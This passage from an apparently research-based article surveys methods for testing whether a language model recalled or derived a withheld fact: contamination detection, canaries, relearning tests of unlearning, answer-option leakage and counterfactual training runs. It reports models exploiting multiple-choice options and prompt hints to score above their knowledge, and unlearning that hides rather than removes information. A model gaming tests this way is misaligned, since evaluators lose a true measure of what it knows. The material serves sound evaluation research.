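That last result is less impressive for individual passages. In one of the half-and-half runs, GPT-3.5 picked out 48 originals, but the published precision and recall imply that it had trained on only 35 of them. The 13 false alarms nearly cancelled out the 15 passages it missed, so these errors hardly affect an estimate of how much of a dataset leaked, but they matter a great deal when the question is whether the model trained on a particular passage. The quiz also detects only verbatim exposure, as the researchers acknowledge. If the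 synonyms leave the meaning intact, all four versions of a sentence about xenon state the withheld fact, so knowing the fact would not help a model pick out the original.

### Adding examples from the same dataset

Zawalski and colleagues propose a test called CoDeC, short for Contamination Detection via Context. The tester measures how well a model predicts a sample from a dataset, then puts another sample from the same dataset in front of it and measures again. With an unfamiliar dataset, the extra sample usually helps by showing the model the style and vocabulary. With a dataset the model trained on, it adds little and can disrupt what the model has memorised. The contamination score is the share of samples for which

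Δ(x) = (average log-probability with the extra sample) − (average log-probability without it)

is negative. Zawalski and colleagues treat a score above 80% as a warning sign. They found that about 100 samples give a stable score, and they report an AUC of 99.9% for telling seen datasets from unseen ones.

A high score still doesn't prove that the dataset was in the training data, because training on similar text can also produce one. When the researchers trained a model on questions from MMLU, a large general-knowledge test, its score also became very high on MMLU questions they had held back. Scores on some unseen datasets reached 60%, so they recommend comparing several models on the same data.

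A tester can't run CoDeC on a single statement about xenon. But developers could run it on 100 pages about noble-gas compounds and compare a filtered model with an otherwise similar unfiltered one. A high score for the filtered model would suggest that the filter had let such pages through, but it would not show whether any of them mentioned platinum hexafluoride.

### Why the false-positive rate is unknown

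To choose a threshold for any of these tests, the tester has to know how often the test would flag something the model had never seen. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that nobody outside the company can know this rate for a commercial model. They mean how often the test would flag one particular text if the developers trained the model again and again without it. An outsider can't retrain the model, so testers usually try the test on other unseen texts instead.

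The error rate measured on those other texts can be badly wrong. In one example from the paper, a model that has not trained on the text has a loss on it of 0 in half of training runs and 1 in the rest, while its loss on every other unseen text is 1. If the test flags any text with a loss below 0.5, it wrongly flags this text half the time, but trying it on the other texts would suggest that it never makes a mistake.

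The comparison texts may also differ from the suspect text in ways that affect the loss. A model's training cutoff is the date of its newest training data. News articles from after the cutoff mention events that the training data doesn't cover, which makes them harder to predict. Articles from just before and just after the cutoff are more alike, but the developers may have last collected a given website years before the cutoff, in which case neither set was in the training data. Unpublished drafts of the suspect text could also serve as comparison texts, but they are usually less polished.

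Even with a perfect set of drafts, a model can favor the published version without having been trained on it. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with *Harry Potter*. Suppose J. K. Rowling had drawn her hero's name at random from a list and could just as easily have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained on the web with every excerpt of the books removed would still assign the Harry Potter version a higher probability, because so many web pages discuss him. This would be a false alarm in a copyright case, but it might be a correct one for developers who withheld a fact. If a model was trained on an encyclopedia's summary of Bartlett's paper but not on the paper itself, it has still recalled the fact.

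Developers can get a sound error rate by planting a canary, a random string that nobody would write by chance, in a document before training. If they choose the string at random from 1,000 candidates, a model that never saw it has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of assigning it the highest probability. In general, the false-positive rate for ranking among the top k of N candidates is at most k/N. Before filtering, developers could add such strings to documents that state the xenon fact. If the trained model ranked a planted string highly, that would indicate that its document got through the filter. If it didn't, the document might still have got through without the model memorising the string.

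Zhang and colleagues also accept verbatim extraction as evidence. If a short prompt makes a model reproduce a long, unpredictable passage, the match is very hard to explain by chance. But the experiments on n-gram deletion showed that the model may have learned the passage from near-copies instead of the original.

### How the tests perform in realistic conditions

*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested CoDeC, LLM Dataset Inference and Post-Hoc Dataset Inference on 25 models with up to 27 billion parameters. LLM Dataset Inference combines several loss-based scores over a whole dataset and compares them with the scores for a similar set that the model has not seen. It reports contamination if a statistical test gives a p-value below 0.1. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference uses a small language model to write the comparison set, so it doesn't need a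 natural one.

The methods got 201 of 335 cases right, or 60%. By a count from the paper's tables that treats inconclusive results as failures, LLM Dataset Inference was right in 105 of 144 cases, Post-Hoc Dataset Inference in 25 of 47 and CoDeC in 71 of 144. LLM Dataset Inference had the highest accuracy, at 73%, but always answering "no" would have been right about 67% of the time, because in about two thirds of that method's cases the model had not trained on the data.

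LLM Dataset Inference worked well when it had a good comparison set. On the Pythia models, whose public training data comes with held-back text from the same sources, it was right in 28 of 32 cases. On OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, it wrongly indicated that all three model sizes had been trained on the practice portions of two benchmarks. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that the practice and test portions differ in difficulty or style, and that this difference caused the errors.

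CoDeC's results fit the same explanation. Zawalski and colleagues compared old training data with datasets from after the cutoff. When Zarzecki and colleagues compared seen and unseen portions of the same dataset, CoDeC gave both almost the same score. It could still separate broad groups of data, such as pretraining text and benchmarks that developers used only for evaluation.

Post-Hoc Dataset Inference was limited mainly by too little text. It was right in 12 of 32 cases with 2,000 documents per dataset, and in 23 when the comparison set came from a generator trained on nearly the full source. The researchers used default settings, so careful tuning might improve the results. But a single withheld fact may survive in only a handful of statements, which is far less text than the smallest datasets in the study.

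### Accuracy before and after a cutoff

Testers also compare a model's accuracy on questions from before and after its training cutoff. If the model does worse on the later questions, they usually infer that the earlier ones, or very similar text, were in the training data.

In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2026) report that the size of the drop depends heavily on how the questions are worded. They had OpenAI's o4-mini write 1,643 multi-step questions based on maths and physics papers from a 26-month period. Across eight models, average accuracy on these questions was about 2 points higher after the cutoff. When they instead blanked out terms in the papers' abstracts and asked models to fill them in, accuracy fell after the cutoff, by 0.7 to 2.3 points on these papers and by 3.5 to 5.3 points on papers from an earlier study.

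Rewording existing questions could also remove the drop. GPT-4 and GPT-4o did clearly worse on LiveCodeBench programming problems dated after the models' cutoffs. When o4-mini reworded the problems without changing their solutions, the clear drop disappeared. The effect was less consistent on multiple-choice questions about events from Wikipedia. Rewording turned GPT-4's drop of 1.0 point into a rise of 2.8 points, but it only reduced GPT-4o-mini's drop from 7.6 points to 5.0.

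The same source material was available to the models whichever wording they got, so the absence of a drop doesn't mean the training data was clean. The absence of a drop could also mislead someone testing a model trained only on text from before March 1962. If the model did equally well on discoveries from before and after that date, the tester might suspect that later text had got into the training data. But rewording the questions might just have removed the advantage that familiar wording gave the model on the older discoveries.

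Audits that alter test questions can also go wrong through mistakes. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes five kinds of error that don't show in the final numbers. The researchers found all five in their own case study, including one they introduced while repairing the audit. They recommend that auditors publish a history of such problems alongside their results.

### Relearning tests

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, test for stored facts rather than for signs of particular texts, as the tests above do. They take a set of facts that a model has supposedly unlearned and split it into two groups, chosen so that knowing one group doesn't help anyone infer the other. For example, you usually can't infer the year of one historical event from the year of an unrelated one. They retrain the model on one group and test it on the other.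 The retraining can't have supplied the answers, so if the model now gets them right, it must have been storing those facts all along.

Deeb and Roger measure this with a recovery rate:

Recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model after the same retraining)

Both accuracies are for the facts left out of the retraining. For facts from pretraining, the rate was above 88% for every unlearning method they tried. They concluded that the methods had hidden most of the information without removing it. Stronger unlearning didn't solve the problem, even when it badly damaged the model's other knowledge.

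A recovery rate has to be compared with the rate that guessing would produce. If each question has four options and the original model gets 60% right, a model that has stored nothing will get about 25% right by guessing, which is a recovery rate of about 42% (25/60).

The method suits unlearned models because the original model shows how much there was to recover. A filtered model has no such original, but its developers could give an unfiltered model the same retraining and use its score as the upper reference point, with guessing as the lower one. If the filtered model then did much better than guessing on withheld facts left out of the retraining, it probably learned them from residual text. If it did no better than guessing, it may not have stored the facts, or it may have stored them but be unable to recall them after this retraining or without first writing a reasoning trace.

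This inference works only for facts that the model can't derive, which makes the xenon fact a poor choice. Retraining a model on withheld facts about krypton compounds would teach it that noble gases can react, and it could derive the xenon fact from that. Even retraining on unrelated chemistry might make it more likely to reason about xenon instead of repeating that noble gases are inert. Developers would learn more from testing incidental details, such as the dates of many withheld experiments. If they retrained the model on half the dates and it then produced most of the others, including 23 March 1962, it would almost certainly have stored accounts of those experiments.

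Glarou and Jaggi measure relearning speed by counting how much medical text a filtered model needs to catch up. That count also reflects what the model learns from the text for the first time, so it can't show that the model already stored any particular fact.

### Seeing, storing and using a fact

A model can be trained on a text without storing its content, or store the content of a text it was never trained on, as in the *Harry Potter* example. It can also store a fact without using it in a given answer. For example, a model that can recite a biography of Bartlett may still use the ionisation energies given in a question to work out that xenon reacts.

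*Test of Time* tried to measure more directly whether a model uses a paper it was trained on. It applied influence functions, which estimate how much each training document affects the probability of a particular answer, to 40 papers known to be in OLMo 2's training data, and ranked them among 10,000 training documents. When the question was an abstract with missing terms, the source paper ranked first 77.5% of the time and always in the top three. For multi-step questions that o4-mini had written from the same papers, the source paper ranked first only 17.5% of the time and in the top three 25% of the time.

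The model had seen all 40 papers, so their presence in the training data can't explain the difference. The papers seem to have affected the answers much less when the questions no longer followed the papers' wording. With only 40 papers and an approximate method, this is weak evidence about any one answer, and the model could still have learned something it used from a low-ranked paper. But the result does suggest that if a model can complete a passage about Bartlett, a tester shouldn't assume that the passage also produced the model's answer to a differently worded question about xenon.

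## Did the prompt supply the answer?

Evaluators can test whether the prompt gave away the answer even if they can't see the training data, because they write the prompt and can change it. But such leaks are easy to miss, because the person writing a question usually knows the answer and so finds it hard to notice how much the question reveals.

### Measuring hints in bits

Information theory lets us compare hints in bits. Picking one answer out of N equally likely ones takes log₂ N bits, so a question with 1,024 equally likely answers takes 10. A prompt that lists four options, one of them right, supplies 8 of those bits and leaves 2 for the model. The model therefore contributes at most 2 bits when it answers a four-option question correctly, however obscure the fact.

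Evaluators can also supply information after the model has answered. If they run a question 32 times and report only the one correct answer, their choice can add as much as log₂ 32 = 5 bits, because they had to know the answer to pick it out. Telling the model whether each guess is right has a similar effect, since five yes-or-no replies can single out one of 32 possibilities.

When some answers are likelier than others, evaluators can estimate a hint's value from the share of runs in which the model gives the right answer:

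value of hint in bits = log₂ (share with the hint / share without it)

If a model names xenon in 1 of 64 runs without a hint and in half of them with it, the hint supplied 5 bits. Measuring low rates takes many runs. At a true rate of 1 in 64, a batch of 32 runs has a 60% chance of containing no right answer. The formula also treats all help alike, so a premise that the model had to reason from could score the same as a hint that gives the answer away.

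### Answer options

The answer options can also reveal which one is correct. *Deep Ignorance* tested its filtered models on WMDP-Bio, a four-option biology test on which guessing scores 25%. Always choosing the longest option scored 46%. *Deep Ignorance* also showed three other language models the options without the questions, and they scored between 50% and 55%. One of them had a reported training cutoff before the test's release, so it probably hadn't memorised the test.

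All three models guessed the right option on 405 of the 1,273 questions. The researchers dropped these, leaving 868. The scores below are for models that saw both questions and options.

| Model | All questions | 405 dropped | 868 kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Stronger filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Weaker filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

The filtered models still beat guessing on the 868 questions. They might have known some answers, worked some out from general biology or used hints that the three models had missed. The researchers also removed 197 questions that needed visible options, such as those with "all of the above", and rescored the remaining 1,076 by giving each model only the question. They calculated the probability it assigned to each of the four answers, adjusted for length, and counted the most probable as its choice. The four filtered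 models they tested scored between 24% and 27%, about the same as guessing, while the unfiltered model scored 36%.

Much of the filtered models' apparent knowledge therefore probably came from seeing the options. The comparison is rough, because the two sets contain different questions and the unfiltered model also did worse without visible options. In both sets, the evaluators supplied four candidate answers, so a correct choice conveyed at most 2 bits of information.

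*Deep Ignorance* also found that training on false information often raised the filtered models' scores, though the researchers had expected the models to know even less. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite biology papers to introduce errors, subtle in one version and blatant in another, and added these papers to the last stage of training. The researchers suspect that the papers made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit hints in the test, but they didn't test this explanation. Some true statements may also have survived the rewriting.

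### Testing with the options alone

Dropping the questions that one model can guess from the options alone doesn't protect a test against models that guess better. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, studied 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's examination for appeal-court judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to pick each answer eight times, seeing only the options, in random order. Ovcharov dropped the questions it got right five or more times, which left 8,128. Without the question text, Haiku scored 20% on these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%.

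The three models that helped select the 868 biology questions were much larger than the models *Deep Ignorance* tested, so the selection was probably adequate for those tests. Evaluators who reuse the questions on a stronger model should measure again how well it does from the answer options alone. Using several models to find guessable questions also helps. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for checking multiple-choice tests, takes a majority vote of three models because results differ from model to model.

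An options-only baseline also has to allow for models that favour certain letters. In Ovcharov's tests without the questions, Llama 3.1 8B answered A 92% of the time, and A was right for 29% of the questions. Its score of 29.2% could therefore be mistaken for a sign of leakage. To estimate the score that letter preference alone would produce, Ovcharov multiplied the share of times the model picked each letter by the share of questions for which that letter was right, then added the four products. This gave 28.7% for Llama, almost its whole score. For GPT-5.6 it gave 25.0%, which was 26.5 points below the model's actual score, so letter preference couldn't explain the difference.

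Ovcharov also moved the correct option to A, B, C and D in turn. A model that ignores the content of the options will pick each letter at a fixed rate, so its accuracies in the four positions should add up to 100%. GPT-5.6's accuracies added up to 201%.

A high options-only score doesn't necessarily mean the options are badly written. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) read the reasoning traces of models that had answered school science questions from the options alone. Some models used shallow tricks, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the only number with a 5 in it. More often they recalled relevant facts, eliminated false options or tried to guess the missing question. When a model guessed the question and then answered correctly, its guess matched the real question 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it answered wrongly.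 The researchers treat the traces as soft evidence because a model may not mention a hint it used.

The *Deep Ignorance* scores also suggest that models used their knowledge on the guessable questions. Filtering lowered the models' scores by 16.5 to 24 points on the 405 dropped questions, which it shouldn't have done if they had relied only on superficial features such as length. A model shown only the options "helium, neon, argon, xenon" might choose xenon because it is the easiest of the four to ionise, or because the model remembers that xenon forms compounds. A correct answer on the options-only test therefore shows that the model didn't need the question, but the model may still have known the fact.

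### Asking for an open-ended answer

Evaluators can avoid the problem by letting the model answer in its own words. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, compared the two formats across 27 models. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they could reason with the options in view. Some of that gain is luck. A model that can answer a share F of the questions unaided, and guesses the rest from k options, should get

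F + (1 − F)/k

right. Raman and colleagues call any accuracy above this exploitation. For example, a model that answers 60% unaided should score 70% with four options. If it scores 80%, the other 10 points came from using the options in some way other than blind guessing.

Adding more wrong options is a less reliable fix. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to pick the right answers from the options alone. It scored 39% on MMLU, which has four options per question, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten. Guessing would score 10% on MMLU-Pro. A language model had written the extra wrong options, and they were evidently easy to tell from the right ones.

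Chandak and colleagues recommend giving the model only the question, then having a second model compare the response with a reference answer. They tested this on competition maths, where a program could check the answers independently. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the program and 0 means chance agreement, a second model with only 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97. Multiple-choice grading scored 0.26, mostly because it gave credit to models that couldn't produce the answer themselves.

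For xenon, the reference answer should state that xenon reacts with platinum hexafluoride. If it were only "noble gases can form compounds", the matching model might accept an answer about a different reaction.

### Hints in the wording, examples and feedback

An open-ended question can still presuppose its answer. Evaluators can check by asking whether the question would make sense if the fact were false. For example, "Why does xenon react with platinum hexafluoride?" makes sense only if the two react. Asking "Does xenon react with platinum hexafluoride?" removes that presupposition, but a model might still guess yes because people seldom ask about two specific chemicals that don't react.

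A prompt can also give away a lot by including only the relevant premises. A table of ionisation energies for 100 substances contains 4,950 possible pairs. If a prompt mentions only xenon and the oxygen molecule, its writer has already picked one of those pairs, which supplies up to 12 bits of information. Bartlett already had his result for oxygen, so he had to pick xenon from the other 99 substances, a choice that represents up to 6.6 bits. The true values are lower because a chemist wouldn't consider all the substances equally promising. But even a few bits would be more than the two needed to answer a four-option question.

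Worked examples can show the model which argument to use. If a prompt explains how platinum hexafluoride oxidises oxygen and then asks about xenon, the model can repeat the explanation with one name changed. Examples from other subjects can also reveal the answer. If three solved problems all end with a supposedly impossible reaction taking place, the model may predict the same ending for the fourth.

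In a longer conversation, the evaluator's replies become part of the prompt. If the model suggests helium, argon and xenon, and the evaluator asks it to say more about xenon, that choice supplies up to 1.6 bits of information about the answer. "Are you sure?" is also a hint if the evaluator asks it only after wrong answers. Evaluators can prevent this by writing their follow-up questions in advance and asking them whatever the model says.

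### Documents and search tools

A filtered model can state a withheld fact if someone gives it a document containing the fact. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The researchers designed the questions to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Success on such a test shows that a model can read the passage, but not whether any statement of the fact remained in the training data after filtering.

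The researchers could prevent this with circuit breaking, which is further training that disrupts a model's internal processing of chosen topics. Models trained this way often failed to answer correctly even when the abstract contained the answer. But none of the defences worked when the researchers both retrained the model on the filtered subject and supplied the abstract.

A model with a search tool can find the document itself. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied models that search the web in many steps before answering. They distinguished three levels of leakage on medical tests. At the mildest level, the search results point to a site associated with the test. At the second, the model opens a page with the wording or source of the question but not the answer. At the most serious, the page contains both the question and the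 answer.

The main model Wang and colleagues tested, Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research, found the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in one older test, MedMCQA. For 324 of those questions, it also found a site associated with the test but no other leak. It got 97.5% of these 324 right, compared with 84.4% of the questions for which it found only such a site. Wang and colleagues estimate that leakage raised scores by up to 4% across the six tests they used. The estimate assumes that questions with and without leakage were about equally difficult, which is doubtful because the model did worse on the questions with leakage in two of the tests.

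Wang and colleagues recommend running such tests in an isolated environment and recording all searches and pages. For a question about platinum hexafluoride, evaluators would do best to switch search off, since almost any page about the substance may mention Bartlett. If they can't, they should read everything the model retrieved before crediting it with an inference.

### A ladder of prompts

To find out how much help a model needs, evaluators can write a series of prompts that runs from neutral to leading. A ladder for xenon might look like this:

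| Step | Sample wording | What the prompt adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Describe the chemistry of platinum hexafluoride, including reactions nobody has tried." | The reagent |
| 2 | "Which substances would you expect platinum hexafluoride to oxidise?" | The type of reaction |
| 3 | "Would platinum hexafluoride oxidise any of the noble gases, or none of them?" | The group of elements |
| 4 | "Platinum hexafluoride oxidises the oxygen molecule. Would it oxidise any of the noble gases, or none of them?" | The precedent |
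| 5 | "Platinum hexafluoride oxidises the oxygen molecule, whose ionisation energy is 12.07 eV. Xenon's is 12.13 eV. What would you expect it to do to xenon?" | The gas and the comparison |
| 6 | "Why does xenon react with platinum hexafluoride?" | The fact itself |

The evaluators first decide what counts as a correct answer. They then run every wording the same number of times, each time in a new conversation so that the model can't learn from earlier steps. Finally, they look for the earliest step at which the model reliably gives the fact.

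If the model first succeeds at step 5, the prompt has already specified the gas and the comparison, and the model may only have had to recognize that the two numbers are close. If it first succeeds at step 2, leakage is unlikely because the prompt contained very little of the answer. But a model that recalled text about Bartlett from its training data would also succeed at step 2, so the ladder can't distinguish recall from derivation.

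Three further controls help to find hints that the evaluators have missed.

Someone who doesn't know the answer can write the questions, so that they don't hint at it. This matters especially for models trained only on old text, because their questioners know what scientists discovered later. For xenon, such a person is hard to find, because most people who know enough chemistry to write the question also know the answer. A program could instead fill in one template sentence with each pairing of six noble gases and five metal fluorides, making 30 questions. The xenon question would then be worded like the other 29. If a model answered yes to all 30, its answer on xenon would not be evidence that it had derived or recalled the fact.

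Evaluators can add irrelevant premises as decoys. At step 5, they could replace the two ionisation energies with a table of 20 substances that also lists boiling points, densities and colours. A model that still compares xenon with oxygen has chosen the comparison itself. The decoys have to be plausible, or the model can easily ignore them. If the model fails, the decoys may only have distracted it, so failure doesn't prove that the shorter prompt revealed the answer.

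Finally, evaluators can give the same prompt to a reader without the domain knowledge, either a person who has never studied chemistry or a model trained without chemistry texts. If this reader gets the answer right more often than chance, the prompt probably reveals it. At step 4, such a reader could only guess among six gases and "none". At step 5, the reader might well say that xenon should behave like oxygen because the numbers match. Evaluators should also include a few questions with obvious hints, because a reader who misses those would probably miss subtler ones.

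### Premises and cues

Every solvable problem contains information that points to its solution, so whether a prompt leaks the answer depends on how much the reader has to add. Someone told that platinum hexafluoride oxidises oxygen still has to realise that they should compare ionisation energies, find a noble gas with a value similar to oxygen's and consider whether the resulting crystal would be stable. The statement about oxygen is a premise, because it helps only a reader who can make these inferences. Asking "Why does xenon react?" would instead be a cue, because it gives away the conclusion without requiring any of them.

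Evaluators can look for this difference by measuring how much the same hint helps two readers, one who knows the subject and one who doesn't. Suppose that adding the sentence about oxygen raises a chemistry-trained model's share of correct answers from 1 in 32 to 1 in 4, a gain of 3 bits. If the sentence doesn't help a reader who knows no chemistry, it is acting as a premise. If that reader also gains about 3 bits, the sentence is acting mostly as a cue.

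This comparison can miss how much it helps a model to be given selected premises. A true statement about oxygen may be useless to someone who knows no chemistry, but it can help a chemist narrow down which reactions to consider. Without it, the chemist would have to search through many known reactions, most of them irrelevant. So when a model succeeds with selected premises, the evaluators should credit it only with the inference from those premises, and credit themselves with finding them.

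So at step 5, the model gets credit for only the final inference in Bartlett's argument. At step 2, it also gets credit for finding the right gas to compare with oxygen, unless it was recalling the answer.

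## Would a model trained without the fact still produce it?

A model that recalls Bartlett's experiment and one that can repeat his reasoning may both answer a neutral question correctly. The most direct way to tell them apart is a counterfactual training run, in which a second model is trained in the same way but without any statement of the fact, then asked the same question. Few people can afford to do this at full scale, so much of the evidence comes from smaller models, from experiments that add invented facts to the training data, and from methods that estimate the result of retraining without doing it.

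### Measuring the effect of a set of texts

Two training runs on the same data don't produce the same model. Chance determines the model's initial parameters and the order in which it reads the documents, so one run may pick up a rare fact that another run misses. The comparison therefore has to use averages over several runs. For a set of texts T and a particular question,

effect(T) = (average chance of the answer over runs trained with T) − (average chance of the answer over runs trained without T)

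Evaluators can estimate how likely a model from one training run is to give the answer by asking it the question a few hundred times, each in a new conversation. The models trained with the fact and those trained without it should have the same size, length of training and other training data, and should be given the same prompt.

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, defined a closely related quantity for a single training document x:

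mem(x) = (average performance on x of models trained with x) − (average performance on x of models trained without x)

Performance is the share of a text's tokens that a model predicts correctly from the tokens before them. A press announcement in all capitals scored 0.65, meaning that models trained on it predicted 65 percentage points more of its tokens correctly than models that weren't. A notice about stock options scored 0.04 because it followed a template, so models that hadn't trained on it could learn its wording from other notices.

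For each of three datasets, the researchers trained 400 models with about 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of roughly two million documents. Each document was therefore in the training data for about 100 models and not in the data for about 300, so the researchers could score every document using the same 400 models. Comparing just two models whose training data differed by one document would have been too noisy. Scores from separate groups of 96 models put the documents in nearly the same order.

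They also measured how much training on one document improves a model's predictions of a different text, which they call counterfactual influence. This is closer to what a developer needs, because the other text can be a question and its answer. Training on a news story about a papal memoir raised accuracy on a nearly identical story from another website by 12 points. The gain was 7 points for two differently worded reports of the same ice hockey game.

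Repetition lowers these scores because deleting one copy makes little difference if others remain. Among the roughly 38,000 documents that had near-duplicates in one dataset, the correlation between a document's memorization score and its number of near-duplicates was −0.39. If ten web pages state the xenon fact and developers test them one at a time, they may find that no page has any effect, even though the model recalled the fact. T therefore has to include all ten.

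T should also contain as little as possible besides the fact. A biography of Bartlett states both that platinum hexafluoride reacts with xenon and that it oxidises oxygen. If developers delete the whole biography and the model no longer gives the answer, it may have lost a premise it was reasoning from. They can avoid this by cutting only the sentences that state the fact, so that both groups of models learn the same premises.

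### Two worked cases

Suppose that models trained with the statements about xenon give the correct answer with an average probability of 0.80, and models trained without them with a probability of 0.05. The effect of the statements is 0.75, and recall explains nearly all of the correct answers. In 100 pairs of attempts that differ only in whether the model trained on the statements, the models that did would get 80 right and the others 5. Even if those 5 all fall in pairs where both models succeed, the other 75 of the 80 correct answers, or 94%, depended on the statements. Both groups received the same prompt, so the low probability of 0.05 also shows that the prompt alone revealed little of the answer.

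Now suppose the averages are 0.80 and 0.60, so the effect is only 0.20. Of the 80 correct answers, at least 20 depended on the statements, because only 60 attempts succeeded without them. At most 40 did, because only 40 attempts failed without them. So between 25% and 50% of the correct answers depended on the statements. But the share that came from recall could be higher, because a model that has read about Bartlett may repeat what it read even when it could have worked the answer out.

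The 0.60 is also harder to interpret than the 0.05, because anything the two groups share cancels out of the subtraction but still contributes to the 0.60. The models may have derived the fact, picked it up from the prompt, guessed it, or learned it from a statement that the developers failed to delete. If the question was "Does xenon react with platinum hexafluoride?", a model that answered at random would score 0.50.

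Evaluators must therefore repeat the test with the prompt controls. If the 0.60 comes from a prompt that puts xenon's ionisation energy next to oxygen's, and the rate falls to 0.03 when the prompt mentions only platinum hexafluoride, the models' success depended on the evaluators choosing xenon. If the rate stays near 0.60 with the neutral prompt, and a thorough search has found no residual text, derivation is the best explanation. Evaluators should also ask about neon, which is much harder to ionise. A model that predicts neon will also react is probably not reasoning from ionisation energies.

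### *Deep Ignorance* as a paired experiment

*Deep Ignorance* made this kind of comparison for a whole subject. Its models all had 6.9 billion parameters and the same architecture, and each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then a final 50 billion of higher-quality material. Filtering left less text, so the researchers repeated a small part of it to reach the same total. Under the weaker filter, they also replaced the documents rejected from that final stage with ones that the keyword list had flagged but that had passed the classifier. This kept the amount of science roughly constant, so that a filtered model wouldn't do worse simply because it had trained on less of it.

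On the biology test without visible answer options, the unfiltered model scored about 12 points higher than the model with the stronger filter, which did no better than guessing. The removed documents therefore account for all of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. Filtering had much less effect on general knowledge. On MMLU, the unfiltered model scored 44.9%, compared with 43.2% with the stronger filter and 44.8% with the weaker one.

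The filtered models might have done badly because their training data contained fewer multiple-choice questions. The researchers checked this by training the unfiltered model and one filtered model on about 99,000 extra multiple-choice documents. Both models' scores on the harder-to-guess biology questions rose by about 2 points, so the gap stayed about the same.

The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on 305 million tokens of papers from the removed subject, for up to 10,000 steps (a step is one update of the parameters). The filtered models resisted relearning much better than models that had only been through circuit breaking or similar treatment after ordinary training. The difference was even clearer after training on unrelated Wikipedia text. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on the removed subject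 didn't change. A model that has stored knowledge but fails to produce it can often recover it after a little unrelated training, so this is good evidence that the filtered models had never stored much of it. The researchers point out that 10,000 steps is not very many in absolute terms.

The experiment provides less evidence about whether a model can derive a particular fact, because the filters removed whole documents, which would have contained premises as well as conclusions. For xenon, this would be like deleting most pages about noble gases and fluorine chemistry. A model that then failed to predict Bartlett's compound might reason well but lack the premises it needs.

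The researchers also released only one model for each filter setting, so nobody can calculate how much the scores would vary between repeated runs. Their results on LAMBADA suggest that this variation could matter. LAMBADA tests whether a model can guess the last word of a passage, so filtering out biology should hardly affect the scores. Yet the unfiltered model scored 47.1%, while four models with different combinations of filters scored between 47.3% and 54.1%. The 12-point effect on the biology test is more convincing because all four filtered models scored close to 25%.

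### How many copies would be enough?

If a search can't rule out that 60 statements of the fact survived the filter, developers can run a dose-response experiment to find out whether 60 would be enough for the model to learn it. They add statements of invented facts to the training data, varying the number of statements per fact, and measure how well the model recalls each fact.

For example, developers could invent 400 facts such as "the dye veltrin turns green in lemon juice" and split them at random into four groups of 100. They would include 0, 1, 10 or 100 statements of each fact in the training data, depending on its group, wording every statement differently and scattering them through the data. This would test all four amounts in one training run, and the unstated facts would show how often the model guesses correctly. Suppose the model gave the right answer for 2% of the unstated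 facts, 3% of those stated once, 20% of those stated 10 times and 90% of those stated 100 times. Then one or two statements of a withheld fact left in the training data couldn't plausibly explain why a model reliably states it, but 60 might.

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) describes a large experiment of this type. The researchers trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens of web text, and inserted each test passage 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The passages included extracts from books, benchmark questions with their answers, and biographies of invented people with a birthplace, university, occupation and email address. Before training, the researchers searched the web text for matches and removed 7,540 documents so that the number of copies would be accurate. They also trained matching models without any insertions.

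The table shows how well the loss separates inserted passages from passages the researchers held back. The scores are AUCs for the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Copies inserted | Little-read books | Invented biographies | MMLU questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
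| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A single copy left almost no detectable trace in the loss, but the loss doesn't directly measure recall. On three of the benchmarks, the models trained on 100 billion tokens answered more questions correctly after seeing them once. After only 16 copies of a biography, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens could pick out a missing detail nearly every time if it saw the rest of the biography, but it did much worse when it saw only the person's name. A question about xenon that includes details from an account of Bartlett's experiment could help a model in the same way. The researchers describe their tests as setting a lower limit on what a model has memorized, because a different question may bring out more.

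The number of copies needed also depends on how the developers train the model:

- With the same number of copies, the models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less on nearly all tasks than those trained on 100 billion.
- The 8-billion-parameter models memorized more than the 1-billion-parameter models, and needed fewer copies.
- When the researchers inserted passages only in the first quarter of training, the final model had forgotten them. When they inserted all the copies in the last quarter, it memorized more than when the copies were spread throughout.

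If only the ratio of copies to training text mattered, 16 copies in 100 billion tokens would correspond to 2,400 in the 15 trillion tokens used for Llama 3. That is probably too high for a large model, because larger models need fewer copies. The experiment also used only two sizes of training set, which is too few to show whether the ratio holds over such a wide range.

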